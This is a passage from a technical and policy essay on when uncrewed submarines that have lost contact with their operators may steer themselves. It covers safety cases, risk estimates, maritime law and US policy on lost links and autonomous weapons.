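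Real takeovers can take minutes. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They estimated needing an average of 2.9 minutes to get there and understand an emergency, and the longest estimate was 10 minutes. More experienced masters did not report being faster. For their most stressful call, the masters remembered having about eight minutes before it was too late to act.

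The masters also found people more helpful than alarms. In 37 of these stressful cases, they rated the junior officer's handover as fully effective 27 times and the bridge alarms 18 times. When software hands over an uncrewed submarine, the operator has only its messages to go on. The masters' ratings are based on a small group's memories, not measurements, and a remote operator at a console would not have to climb stairs first. Wróbel and colleagues mention other studies that suggest a person already in the control room needs 20 seconds or more.

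Even so, the figures weaken the case for relying on a person in a fast emergency. A submarine diving at 3.5 metres per second would descend about 600 metres in 2.9 minutes. Bainbridge herself held that failures lasting only seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure would be too severe.

In *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, a study of remotely controlled inland ships for the Dutch government, Schipper and Hijdra (2025) list a failed changeover between ship and shore among 11 main risks. In case the link is lost, they want a competent operator to stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback, such as software that can hold a safe position or track. An uncrewed submarine has no wheelhouse, so it needs the fallback. But software can hold a position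 or track without choosing a destination.

Training is the obvious remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if they can't, train in a simulator. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends that remote operators show they can handle degraded sensors, delayed communications and emergency handovers, not just complete a course. Training for submarine operators should include taking over a vehicle that has spent several hours on a route they did not choose.

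Operators lose almost no practice if the software chooses the course only after they have disengaged, because they still steer on ordinary days. If it also chooses the course on ordinary days for convenience, they may be unprepared when the link returns in the middle of an emergency. This second arrangement is the more tempting one on a crewed submarine. In the 2026 opinion article *You can't just add autonomy*, Gladman, a naval architect who works on submarines, asks for clear boundaries of authority, predictable transitions and an unmistakable override. He wants designers to plan these from the start, together with the control room.

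### Which objections justify a ban

An objection justifies a complete ban only if it applies wherever the vehicle is and a fixed default would avoid the problem it raises. None of the five objections meets both conditions, but some justify a ban in particular circumstances.

The strongest argument is for banning the software from choosing a destination when a fault may have corrupted its position or heading data and no independent sensor can check them. Without reliable data, the software could not tell the possible routes apart. When the sensors are sound, common-cause faults, which affect several systems at once, justify only wider clearances and a separate controller.

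The danger to other people justifies banning any vehicle heavy enough to hurt them from choosing its own course in busy water, at least until its software can reliably detect nearby vessels and their gear. In empty water, the difficulty of searching for a missing vehicle justifies only requiring operators to file a set of routes in advance.

A general-purpose language model should not make the final decision on the course when no person can review its plan. A conventional planner can, as long as it has tested orders and firm limits. The ban on language models need not be permanent, and Celi and colleagues do not rule out a role in direct control for future models.

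The argument that comes closest to justifying a general ban is that nobody can write limits for situations they haven't foreseen. But under an ice shelf, preset responses can also fail in unforeseen situations, and staying put usually means losing the vehicle. The risk is still a good reason to give the software only a few familiar options under the ice, and to forbid it from choosing a new destination wherever the vehicle can safely wait or surface.

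Loss of skill justifies regular practice and a rule that the software must return the choice of course when a competent operator is ready to take it, but it does not justify banning the software from steering in emergencies.

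## What a safety case would have to show

Even with these limits and exceptions, somebody has to decide whether a particular vehicle, with its own sonar, battery and software, is good enough to be allowed to steer itself when its operator disengages. Aerospace and other safety-critical industries often use a safety case for such decisions, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

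The claim is what the designers want others to accept. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records, and the argument explains why they support the claim. Suppose the claim is that a vehicle can get home on half its charge, and the evidence is a battery test in a warm laboratory. The test may be accurate, but the vehicle will operate in water near freezing, where batteries hold less usable charge. A fact like this, which keeps accurate evidence from supporting a claim, is called a defeater. In a good safety case, the designers list the defeaters they looked for and explain how they ruled each one out.

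### Turning the permission into a claim

One narrow permission would let the vehicle choose its own route back to the ship after it loses its link under ice. A person has already chosen the destination, so the software decides only how to get there.

Designers can't test a rule that permits the vehicle to steer itself, so they need a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, they might claim that if the vehicle loses both its fibre and its acoustic link under drifting sea ice, within 20 kilometres of the ship, it will come within range of the ship's beacons at least 99 times in 100. The 99 is only an illustration, and the vehicle's owner has to choose the actual figure, partly by comparing it with the chance of rescue if the vehicle stays put. Under sea ice, with an icebreaker nearby, waiting may work so well that a 90 per cent chance of getting home would be no improvement.

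As worded, this claim doesn't cover ice shelves or a ship that has left, but it does cover a vehicle whose link failed because of an onboard fault, which may have damaged something else as well. The designers could restrict the claim to healthy vehicles, but then they would also have to show that the software can tell whether the vehicle is healthy.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) reports how discussion groups approached safety cases for four kinds of robot. The group on nuclear robots wanted to limit safety claims to the system's autonomous parts. The underwater group wanted the case to focus on whether the robot can perceive and interpret unpredictable surroundings without human oversight. For the trip home, that question divides into six sub-claims.

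The vehicle must detect that it has lost the link, without mistaking every short outage for a lasting one. Engineers would need recordings of outages in similar ice, and trials in which someone on the ship switches off the modem without warning. This sub-claim fails if ordinary outages often outlast the timer, or if the ship's automatic signals keep restarting the timer after the vehicle's own reports have stopped reaching the ship.

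The submarine must also estimate its position well enough to find the beacons. On every trial trip, the crew can compare the computed position on arrival with the true one. If the software's margin of error should contain the true position 95 per cent of the time, the true position should fall outside it on one or two trips in 30. If that happens on five or more trips, the engineers should stop trusting the margin, because a correct margin would produce that many misses less than 2 per cent of the time. If the ice never rotates during the trials, even a perfect record would show little about how accurate the estimates are when it does.

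The route must leave enough clearance, and the vehicle must be able to follow it. Engineers can run the planner on thousands of ice maps and have a separate program check every route. Those checks do not help if the ice has moved since it was mapped, or if the planner treats unmapped water as open water.

Obstacle avoidance has to work many times on one trip. Suppose the vehicle meets 50 ice keels on the way home and hits any keel that its sonar misses. If the sonar misses one keel in 1,000, the chance of a collision is nearly 5 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the sonar can miss no more than about one in 5,000. If the vehicle has to cross a field of broken ice, trials among smooth, widely spaced keels would not show that its sonar is reliable enough.

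The safety case would have to show, with evidence gathered in cold water, that the vehicle has enough energy. A 20-kilometre trip at one metre per second takes 5.6 hours, or 6.2 hours against a steady current of 0.1 metres per second. If the cold cut the life of an eight-hour battery by a fifth, 6.4 hours would remain, and one detour around a large keel could use up the 0.2-hour margin. A faulty charge gauge would defeat this sub-claim even if the battery were big enough.

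Finally, an operator must be able to take control again when contact returns. The crew should test this by restoring the link at awkward moments, such as halfway round a keel, and giving control to someone who hasn't been following the trip. The sub-claim fails if the vehicle carries out an order from before contact was lost, or if operators often steer into danger in the first few minutes after taking over.

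Six good sub-claims can still add up to a weak claim. If each holds on 99 per cent of trips and the failures are independent, all six hold on only 94 per cent:

0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94

For 99 per cent overall, each condition has to hold on about 99.8 per cent of trips. Common-cause faults do not lower the overall figure, because failures that occur together spoil only one trip. But they do mean that the safety case cannot rely on one part of the vehicle to make up for another.

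### When "return" is the wrong command

The list of sub-claims may be missing something. To check it, engineers can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the search for unsafe commands that can also serve as a basis for onboard risk models. Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, in *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, set it out in four steps:

1. Define the system, what controls it, and what each controller needs to know.
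2. List the hazardous events and the constraints that would prevent them.
3. Find the commands that would violate a constraint.
4. Work out the situations in which each of those commands could occur, and their causes.

In the third step, the analysts consider four ways in which a command can be unsafe. The table applies them to the command "return".

| What is wrong with the command | Example under ice | Constraint that would prevent it |
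|---|---|---|
| It is missing | The ship's automatic signals keep arriving, so the vehicle never starts back, although nobody is receiving its reports | Count a signal only if it acknowledges a recent report |
| It is unsafe in the situation | The operator has stopped the vehicle because a mooring line lies across its way home | A stop order overrides "return" |
| It comes too early or too late | The vehicle waits for the link until it has too little charge to get home | Leave by a latest departure time |
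| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The vehicle passes the ship without detecting the beacons and keeps going | End the approach after a set distance and begin a search |

The fourth step often turns up problems that a list of broken parts would miss. For example, a vehicle might be heading home along the edge of a shadow zone, where one message gets through every 15 minutes. The software treats each message as the operator's return, so it cancels the trip home and holds position. Six minutes later the timer runs out and the vehicle sets off again, so it travels for only nine minutes in every 15. At that rate the whole trip would take 9.3 hours instead of 5.6, and a vehicle with eight hours of charge would not complete it, even though the modem, timer and motors all worked as designed. Requiring an explicit order to end a return prevents this.

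In Utne and colleagues' method, analysts also list the process variables, which make up the controller's picture of the system. For "return", these include the ship's position, the remaining charge and the state of the link. For each variable, an analyst would ask how the software's value could differ from the true one, and whether "return" would then be unsafe.

STPA does not give probabilities, and it can only find problems within the boundary that the analysts draw. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) warn that safety assurance often focuses narrowly on the technology and neglects the people and organisations around it. Analysts who drew the boundary around the submarine alone would leave out the ship's crew, who have to keep the beacons in the water and stay near the meeting point. If the captain moved the ship to escape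 ice pressure, the claim could fail even if the vehicle had no fault.

### York's guidance and recent marine work

Much of the guidance on safety cases for autonomous systems comes from the University of York. Its *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (2022) sets out a method for systems that can make decisions free from direct human control. According to the university's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022), SACE was the first method to define a detailed process for creating a safety case for such systems. Engineers start from the system together with its environment. This suits a submarine, because the same return software may be acceptable under sea ice but not in a shipping lane.

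Molloy (2025), in *The transformation of maritime operations*, recommends safety cases for autonomous vessels in general. Maritime rules increasingly set goals and leave designers to show how they meet them, and a safety case is one way to do that. But few people in the industry have experience with such rules, and Molloy reports that this has delayed approval even for trials. Without trials, the submarine's designers cannot get much of the evidence that the safety case needs.

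A York doctoral thesis by Twomey (2025) offers a framework specifically for maritime autonomy and remote control, to help engineers assemble evidence that a system is "Acceptably Safe". The framework includes layers of protection and a design envelope.

*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) also gives a worked example of evidence, for an autonomous underwater maintenance vehicle that can work with or without human supervision. The main hazard is a collision with underwater structures, which either the operator or the software could cause. A safety component called the Last Response Engine monitors the vehicle and enforces limits on what it does.

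The researchers used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that their model of this engine is free of deadlock, meaning it can never reach a state from which it cannot continue. They could not use the available model checker because the model contains real-number parameters.

Such a proof covers every state of the model, which no number of dives could do. For the trip home, it could support the sub-claim on route choice by showing that the program that vetoes unsafe routes never freezes. It would not show that the veto was right, because a program that never freezes can still act on a wrong depth. The safety case would also have to show that the software on the vehicle matches the model.

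### How many trips home would be enough

The most direct evidence would be a long record of vehicles that lost their link and came home. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successful trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a record that clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is poor for small numbers, so the table uses the exact formula.

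| Trips with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Autosub3's six successful missions under Pine Island Glacier are compatible with a loss rate of more than one in three missions. Ran had completed more than 40 missions before it vanished. Even if all of them had been under ice, 40 missions without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of 7 per cent, so Ran's disappearance need not mean that anything about the vehicle had changed.

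To support the claim that 99 trips in 100 would be free of failure, the team would need to complete about 300 trips without one. At one trip a day in a two-month season, that would take five years. One failure would raise the requirement to more than 470 trips.

An owner who can accept more risk needs far fewer clean trips. About 29 are enough to show a failure rate below 10 per cent. If the vehicle loses both its links on one dive in ten, a 10 per cent failure rate on the way home means losing one vehicle in 100 dives. Some research teams might accept that for an uncrewed vehicle if it endangers nobody.

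The formula assumes that the trips are independent and the failure rate stays the same. Three hundred trips from one spot in one week would mostly test the same ice 300 times. Vehicles also change. Griffiths and Trembanis report that by September 2005, eight of the first ten Seagliders had been lost, but only two of the next twelve. The pooled loss rate of 45 per cent describes neither group. Trips made before a major change to the return software should likewise count for less.

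*A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* points out that counting losses suits a product that exists in many identical copies. But counting them does not explain how a fault and the surroundings combine to cause a loss. With one vehicle and a few dozen missions, engineers usually have to add expert judgement.

### What ten experts made of Autosub3's faults

Before Autosub3 went to Pine Island Glacier, Griffiths had estimated its chances himself. Critics objected that he was close to the team that built it. He and Trembanis acknowledged that the arrangement was open to criticism, though Trembanis considered it a strength, and they responded by asking outsiders. They called the problem "trans-scientific", meaning that people can state it in scientific terms but cannot solve it by science alone.

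Ten specialists from outside Britain, with between 18 months and 24 years of experience, estimated how likely each of 63 faults from Autosub3's records would be to cause the loss of the vehicle in four environments. Eight answered that question directly, and their answers form the main risk model. The other two, and one of the eight, answered a differently worded version. Brito and colleagues averaged the estimates for each fault, giving more weight to experts who had expressed more confidence in their answer.

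| Environment | Estimate for the median fault | Level exceeded by the worst 5% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Open water | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Coastal water | 2.1% | 9.0% |
| Sea ice | 8.8% | 36% |
| Ice shelf | 17% | 75% |

These are probabilities of loss once a fault has occurred, so they are not the risk of a mission. To get that, the team arranged the faults by the distance at which they had appeared. At each fault, they multiplied the vehicle's chance of survival by

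1 − (probability that the fault causes a loss ÷ number of missions that got that far)

If 20 missions reached 50 kilometres and one then had a fault with a 40 per cent chance of causing a loss, the chance of survival falls by 2 per cent at that point.

The estimates behind the averages varied widely. One fault, a failure of the homing mode, sent Autosub3 off in an uncontrolled direction. This is the fault that matters most for a vehicle returning by itself. Estimates of the chance that it would cause a loss under an ice shelf ranged from 1 to 90 per cent. The weighted average was 48 per cent, but another standard way of combining the same estimates gave 24 per cent. The team rejected the second method because a single estimate of zero makes the combined estimate zero, which happened for 35 of the 63 faults in open water.

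Some of the disagreement came from misunderstandings. For example, two experts rated a loose rudder as if it had appeared mid-mission, although the crew had found and repaired it before launch. Brito and colleagues recommended that experts revisit several such answers, but calculated the campaign's risk from the original ones. The rest was harder to resolve, and the team divided the experts into optimists and pessimists. Technical knowledge may not settle which group to believe, since the team cites evidence that such knowledge does not make people's probability estimates less biased.

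For the least demanding plan at Pine Island Glacier, the optimists' answers gave a 26 per cent chance of losing the vehicle and the pessimists' gave 56 per cent. For the most demanding plan, the figures were 64 and 96 per cent. The vehicle's owner would accept only 10 to 23 per cent, depending on the plan.

The team then recalculated the risk. They left out the faults from one mission because they had understood and fixed the causes, gave credit for successful runs before the ice shelf, and assumed that people would monitor the vehicle in open water first. They chose the monitoring distance that brought each plan's risk down to the owner's limit. These calculations used only the optimists' answers, and for the ice shelf only two of the eight experts were optimists. The measures were sensible, and Autosub3 came back. But a reviewer of a safety case should have asked for the same calculation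 with the pessimists' answers, which would have required a longer monitoring distance or a higher limit.

*A Bayesian Approach for Predicting Risk of Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Loss* shows how to reuse such estimates without consulting the experts again for each voyage. It adjusts the estimates for how thick the sea ice is, how much of the surface it covers, and how well the support ship can break it. That would help with the return claim, because a vehicle that fails on its way home may still survive if the ship can reach it. The method cannot correct mistakes in the original estimates.

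### A model of the operator and vehicle together

Most risk estimates for AUVs cover the vehicle and leave out the people. Thieme and Utne (2017), in *A risk model for autonomous marine systems and operation*, tried to include both in a Bayesian belief network. In this kind of diagram, each factor has a few possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the factors that influence it.

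The joint performance of the operators and the vehicle is at the top, and it is either adequate or inadequate. It depends directly on how well the vehicle's autonomous functions perform and how well the operators perform. The performance of the autonomous functions depends on their reliability and on the vehicle's awareness of its situation. The operators' performance depends on training, experience, fatigue, workload, trust in the vehicle and several other factors.

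Thieme and Utne had too little data to fill in the tables, so they used templates. If one factor strongly influences another, the worst state of the first gives a 90 per cent chance of the worst state in the second, compared with 60 per cent if the influence is weak. When several influences combine, strong ones count three times as much as weak ones. For joint performance, the weights depend on how autonomous the vehicle is. They chose level 7 on their ten-level scale for a pre-programmed AUV, and at that level the vehicle's functions count for 65 per cent and the operators for 35 per cent.

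Suppose the vehicle's functions perform badly but the operators perform well. The template gives a 90 per cent chance of inadequate joint performance for the first and 1 per cent for the second:

0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.01 ≈ 59%

The average makes sense while the operators can intervene. Once the link is lost, a good operator cannot compensate for bad software, so the chance should be close to 90 per cent. A safety case for a solo return would therefore have to change this part of the model.

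The case study concerned a REMUS 100, a small survey AUV at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. The model gave a 28.5 per cent chance of inadequate joint performance. That is not a 28.5 per cent chance of losing the vehicle, and Thieme and Utne left the connection with mission success to later work. With every adjustable factor at its best, the chance of adequate performance was 95.1 per cent, and with every one at its worst it was 23.4 per cent. They also changed the factors one at a time:

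| Factor | Change in adequate performance at its best | Change at its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of autonomous functions | +7.1 points | more than −25 points |
| Vehicle's awareness of its situation | +4.4 points | more than −25 points |
| Operators' training | +5.8 points | −2.5 points |
| Operators' experience | +5.3 points | −2.2 points |

They concluded that the laboratory had most to gain from better-trained, more experienced operators and from more reliable functions with better awareness. Training already scored badly, so a further decline in it could not make things much worse. Two operators gave these scores when the laboratory had completed only 12 missions, so the scores may describe a new team more than AUV operators in general.

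Thieme and Utne gave the vehicle's functions 65 per cent of the weight in the model, so those functions were bound to have a strong influence. They nevertheless took that influence as a sign that the model reflects reality. They had hardly any independent data to test it, only records of nine missions by the same vehicle. One mission ended early because a thruster failed, and nobody had documented the circumstances. The model is more useful for finding weak points in an operation than for providing a number for a safety case.

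A companion model, *Risk modeling of autonomous underwater vehicle operation focusing on the human operator* (2015), covers the narrower question of whether operators will notice a fault that the vehicle's own software does not detect. Its factors include the operators' trust in the system, extra workload, delays and lost status messages. This matters to the return claim mostly before the link fails, when an operator might notice a drifting compass and recall the vehicle in time. After that, no status messages arrive, so a safety case cannot rely on operators noticing a fault until contact returns.

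### What simulation can add

A computer can simulate 3,000 trips home overnight. If none of them fails, the failure rate in the simulator is probably below 0.1 per cent, but the result says nothing about causes of failure that the program leaves out. The real failure rate is at most the sum of two parts:

failure rate ≤ rate from causes in the simulator + rate from all other causes

More simulated trips reduce the uncertainty only in the first part. If the same team has made 60 successful trips at sea, the upper bound on the real failure rate is still about 5 per cent, unless they have good evidence that the simulator includes nearly everything that matters.

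Simulation is better at finding failures than at proving there are none. Suppose 60 of 10,000 simulated trips fail, and the ice had rotated by more than five degrees in 50 of those 60. The engineers could change the software, or let the submarine steer itself only when the ice rotates less. They could then spend their few days at sea testing trips close to that limit. Without the simulator, they might have spent those days on easy trips and learned very little.

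Trials can also test the simulator. Before each trip, the engineers write down the simulator's predicted arrival error and battery use, then compare them with the measurements. This can reveal problems that a record of success or failure would miss. For example, if the beacons have a range of one kilometre and the vehicle arrives 900 metres off when the simulator predicted 200, the trip counts as a success, but either the vehicle or the simulator has a serious problem.

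Tests can combine real and simulated parts too. A team could replay recorded sonar data through the obstacle software. By the 3/n rule, showing that the software misses fewer than one keel in 5,000 would take about 15,000 different keels without a miss. Recordings from many voyages are a far more realistic source for that many keels than one vehicle's trips home. The team could also send the real vehicle through open water while its software receives a simulated ice ceiling. If the return fails, the vehicle can surface and the crew can collect it. This trial would test the battery, motors and software together, but not the sonar under real ice or the gyrocompass at high latitude.

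Thieme and Utne recommend simulator studies of the operators. A team could use these to measure how well operators take over a vehicle halfway home. After each software update, engineers can rerun all the same simulated trips and look for changes in the vehicle's behaviour, which helps them decide which earlier sea trials to repeat.

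## Maritime rules, naval policy and armed vehicles

The law may forbid a vehicle's route even if a good safety case has persuaded its owner that it will find its way back. No international code appears to specifically cover an uncrewed submarine whose operator has disengaged. Owners must rely on a code for autonomous cargo ships, collision regulations for ships with people on the bridge, and a treaty article that requires submarines to surface near foreign coasts. Navies are exempt from some of these rules and have their own policies on weapons.

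### The code for autonomous cargo ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous surface ships, known as the MASS Code. The text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The code is voluntary, and governments have been able to apply it since 1 July 2026. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, but first wants to collect experience from real ships. A working group should start planning this phase in December 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

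The code almost certainly does not cover submerged vehicles. Its title refers to surface ships, and it applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. It invites governments to apply it to ships of less than 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) as far as practicable, but its navigation chapter has nothing on diving. It also excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. The code is still worth testing against the case of a submarine because it contains the most recent agreement among governments on who may change an autonomous ship's course.

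Under the code, a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and must have the means to intervene when necessary. The master may be on board or in a control centre ashore. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. The master must check and approve a voyage plan, and any change to it, before the software may use it. The software may act to avoid a collision and may depart from the route within preset limits. If conditions call for a larger departure, it must alert the master.

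A ship that can't stay within its operating envelope has to enter a fallback state. Engineers must define this state in advance, be able to test it, and show that it doesn't put people, other ships or the marine environment at intolerable risk. A ship that loses its communications link enters a fallback state only "when necessary", so a short outage doesn't have to interrupt the voyage.

Applied to a submarine that has lost its link, these provisions would sort its options roughly as follows:

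| What the software does | Would the code allow it? |
|---|---|
| Goes round an obstacle within the preset limits | Yes |
| Follows a return route that the master approved before launch | Yes |
| Picks one of three destinations that the master approved | Probably, if the master also approved the rule for picking |
| Picks a destination that nobody named | Probably not |

The master has to verify that a plan is correct, which is hard to do for a destination nobody has named yet. This is a problem for the last option, even if a designer argues that approving the planning software means approving any plan it produces.

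Under the code, crew or remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over from the software. This provision would not work under water, and it would have ruled out Autosub3's missions under Pine Island Glacier, which were mostly out of contact. A version for submarines could instead require the master's approval before contact ends and a working override whenever contact returns.

Other provisions would also suit submarines. Risk assessments must consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, such as the flooded pod that disables both a modem and a depth gauge. Simulation may support full-scale tests but not replace them. A ship may begin operating under a provisional certificate while tests continue, if it has extra safeguards. A similar rule for submarines would ease the delays Molloy reports in approving trials.

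### Keeping a look-out with nobody on board

The international collision regulations of 1972 require every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times by sight, hearing and any other suitable means available. They make no exception for uncrewed vessels, and the MASS Code requires autonomous ships to comply with them.

The regulations apply to vessels "upon" the sea, so lawyers can dispute whether they cover a submerged vessel, or whether a small AUV counts as a vessel. The dispute matters less once the AUV is at the surface, where it can damage a yacht whatever its legal status. A prudent designer would write the software as if the duty applied as soon as the AUV starts to rise.

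Suppose an AUV pauses 30 metres down to listen for ships, then rises at half a metre per second. The ascent takes a minute, during which a ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 460 metres. The AUV must therefore be able to detect ships at least that far away in every direction, and further if it will wait at the surface for a satellite fix. An upward-looking sonar, or a camera in clear water, might detect a yacht drifting with its engine off, which listening will not reveal.

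The regulations also give some priority to a vessel "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require because of exceptional circumstances. A submarine that has lost its operator does not qualify if its software can still steer. One with dead motors might, but it would have to show two red lights at night or two black balls by day. An AUV's emergency battery should therefore be able to power those lights as well as a beacon.

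Classification societies, which set technical standards for vessels and inspect them, cover submerged vehicles. The dead man's handle in the Iranian society's rules is for crewed submersibles. Germanischer Lloyd, now part of DNV, published rules for uncrewed submersibles, and Lloyd's Register issued a code for unmanned marine systems in 2017. An owner usually needs a certificate only if a government, an insurer or a customer demands one. A certificate can help show that a vehicle's hull, power supply and controls are sound, but it doesn't give the vehicle the right to enter another state's waters.

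### A short cut through foreign waters

A state's territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from its coast. Article 20 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires submarines and other underwater vehicles in these waters to travel on the surface and show their flag.

Suppose a research AUV loses its link in open water 31 kilometres from a small island that belongs to another state. Its ship is on the far side of the island, and the straight route back passes ten kilometres from the island. The vehicle has enough charge for 68 kilometres.

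| Route home | Length | Distance inside the territorial sea |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 60 km | 40 km |
| Round the island, exactly along the 12-mile limit | 65 km | None, if navigation is perfect |
| Round the island, 5 km outside the limit | 71 km | None |

A route planner without legal constraints will take the straight route. A planner that treats the boundary as an exact line will take the 65-kilometre route. However, at the pessimistic error rate of 10 per cent of distance travelled, the vehicle could be five kilometres off course after 50 kilometres and may enter the territorial sea undetected by its own navigation system. Adding a five-kilometre margin makes the lawful route longer than the vehicle can travel on its battery.

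The vehicle's best option is to surface before reaching the limit. On the surface it can get a satellite fix and, if its radio works, call its ship. The operator can then order it to wait, ask the coastal state for permission to cross, or bring the ship round to collect it. In open water, the software has to choose between breaking the law and losing the vehicle only if the radio has also failed.

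If the submarine has entered a foreign state's territorial sea, crossing on the surface may be lawful under certain conditions. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives ships a right of innocent passage, but it is unsettled whether a small autonomous underwater vehicle counts as a ship. Passage also stops being innocent if the vessel does research or surveys, so the software would have to switch off the survey instruments. An owner who expects to work near a foreign coast should ask for permission before launch.

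If the vehicle crossed submerged in an emergency, the breach might be excused under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a widely used statement of the law. The articles excuse a breach in distress when there is no other reasonable way to save lives, but a vehicle with nobody aboard can't meet that test. They also excuse a breach caused by force majeure, when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes it materially impossible to comply. A strong current might qualify, but a planner's decision to save charge would not.

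Article 20 mainly protects the coastal state's security, since a state that detects an unidentified vehicle under water can't easily tell whether it is carrying a salinity sensor or a weapon. One can reasonably object that an AUV 50 metres below an empty sea endangers nobody, while on the surface it may be hit by a ship. Software should still treat foreign territorial seas, with a margin for navigation error, as closed to submerged travel unless a person has authorised an exception. International straits are different because the convention lets vessels pass through them in their normal mode, which most lawyers take to mean that submarines may stay submerged.

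### US policy on lost links and weapons

US guidance on lost links is older than the MASS Code and much shorter. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007) asks designers to ensure that a system enters a predetermined and expected state if it unexpectedly loses its command link. Any of the fallback actions could qualify, including a return. But people have to be able to expect the result, so a destination that the software chooses during the voyage would be hard to fit within that wording.

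Weapons come under a separate policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains the directive's main distinction. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one can engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets if the platform lost contact. The current definition has the same effect.

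US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), but it requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate Congressional Research Service note on the directive explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously rather than under manual control. If a submarine has been out of contact for a week, that assessment could be a week old when the weapon fires.

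On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new edition appears to have been published by early October. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could compress testing or weaken human judgement. He described the existing directive as a safeguard that keeps autonomous weapons within geographical limits and lets people stop them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that bills in both houses of Congress address the subject. It says the Senate's version is more detailed, but that it is uncertain whether its new rules will become law.

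NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of targeting doctrine that refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official was describing current practice, so both statements can be true. But human monitoring requires a communications link, so a submarine under way at depth would often be unsupervised.

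### Excalibur and Dive-XL

Excalibur is the Royal Navy's experimental uncrewed submarine, about 12 metres long and 19 tonnes. In 2025 the navy announced that operators in Australia had controlled it in British waters, so a person can direct it from the other side of the world when the link works. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Torpedo Fired From Uncrewed Submarine For The First Time By U.S., U.K* on 22 September that Excalibur had fired an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo.

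The launch shows that the submarine can carry and release a large torpedo, but not how much control people had. It would look the same whether an officer gave the order over a live link or the software carried out an instruction loaded before the dive. The Mk 48 torpedo can receive steering commands through a wire from the submarine that launched it, and it can also home in on a target with its own sonar. If Excalibur had no contact with its operators, nobody could use the wire to turn the torpedo away from the wrong ship.

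Anduril's Dive-XL, which the US Navy chose in March 2026, has more published specifications. The programme required a vehicle that could drop various payloads on the seabed. According to Fletcher, the Dive-XL can carry up to three payload modules, which may include smaller underwater vehicles for surveillance or attack. Anduril was to hold an extended demonstration within four months of the contract award. None of the requirements Fletcher lists specifies who may change the route or release a payload when the vehicle is out of contact.

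Anduril's practice with other products is a weak guide to how a navy would use the Dive-XL. Just Security describes the company's Altius drone as able to carry out an entire mission alone, though Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. That restriction came from how people chose to use the drone. A navy could use the Dive-XL with or without the same restriction, and its hull would look the same either way.

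No official public document appears to specify which decisions either submarine's software may make after the link fails. A navy could publish some of this without helping an enemy much. It could state whether the software may pick a new destination, for example, without revealing the destinations or the length of the timer.

### Why permission to steer is not permission to fire

Directive 3000.09 classes weapons by how they select and engage targets, so choosing its own route does not make a submarine an autonomous weapon. Attacking whatever its sonar classifies as hostile would, even if the submarine followed a fixed route.

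Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025 shows that autonomous navigation and target selection can be separate in practice. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing radio contact, but operators selected the final target groups by hand. The separation was not complete, because the drones also had software that could identify and prioritise targets.

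The reasons for permitting autonomous steering don't apply to firing weapons. Software may need to choose a route because the vehicle could be lost if it does nothing, but a vehicle that holds fire usually returns with its torpedoes unused. Turner (2021), in *Uncrewed Subsurface Vessels*, a student paper at the Canadian Forces College, argues that an uncrewed submarine has less need than a crewed one to fire in self-defence, because its destruction would kill no one aboard.

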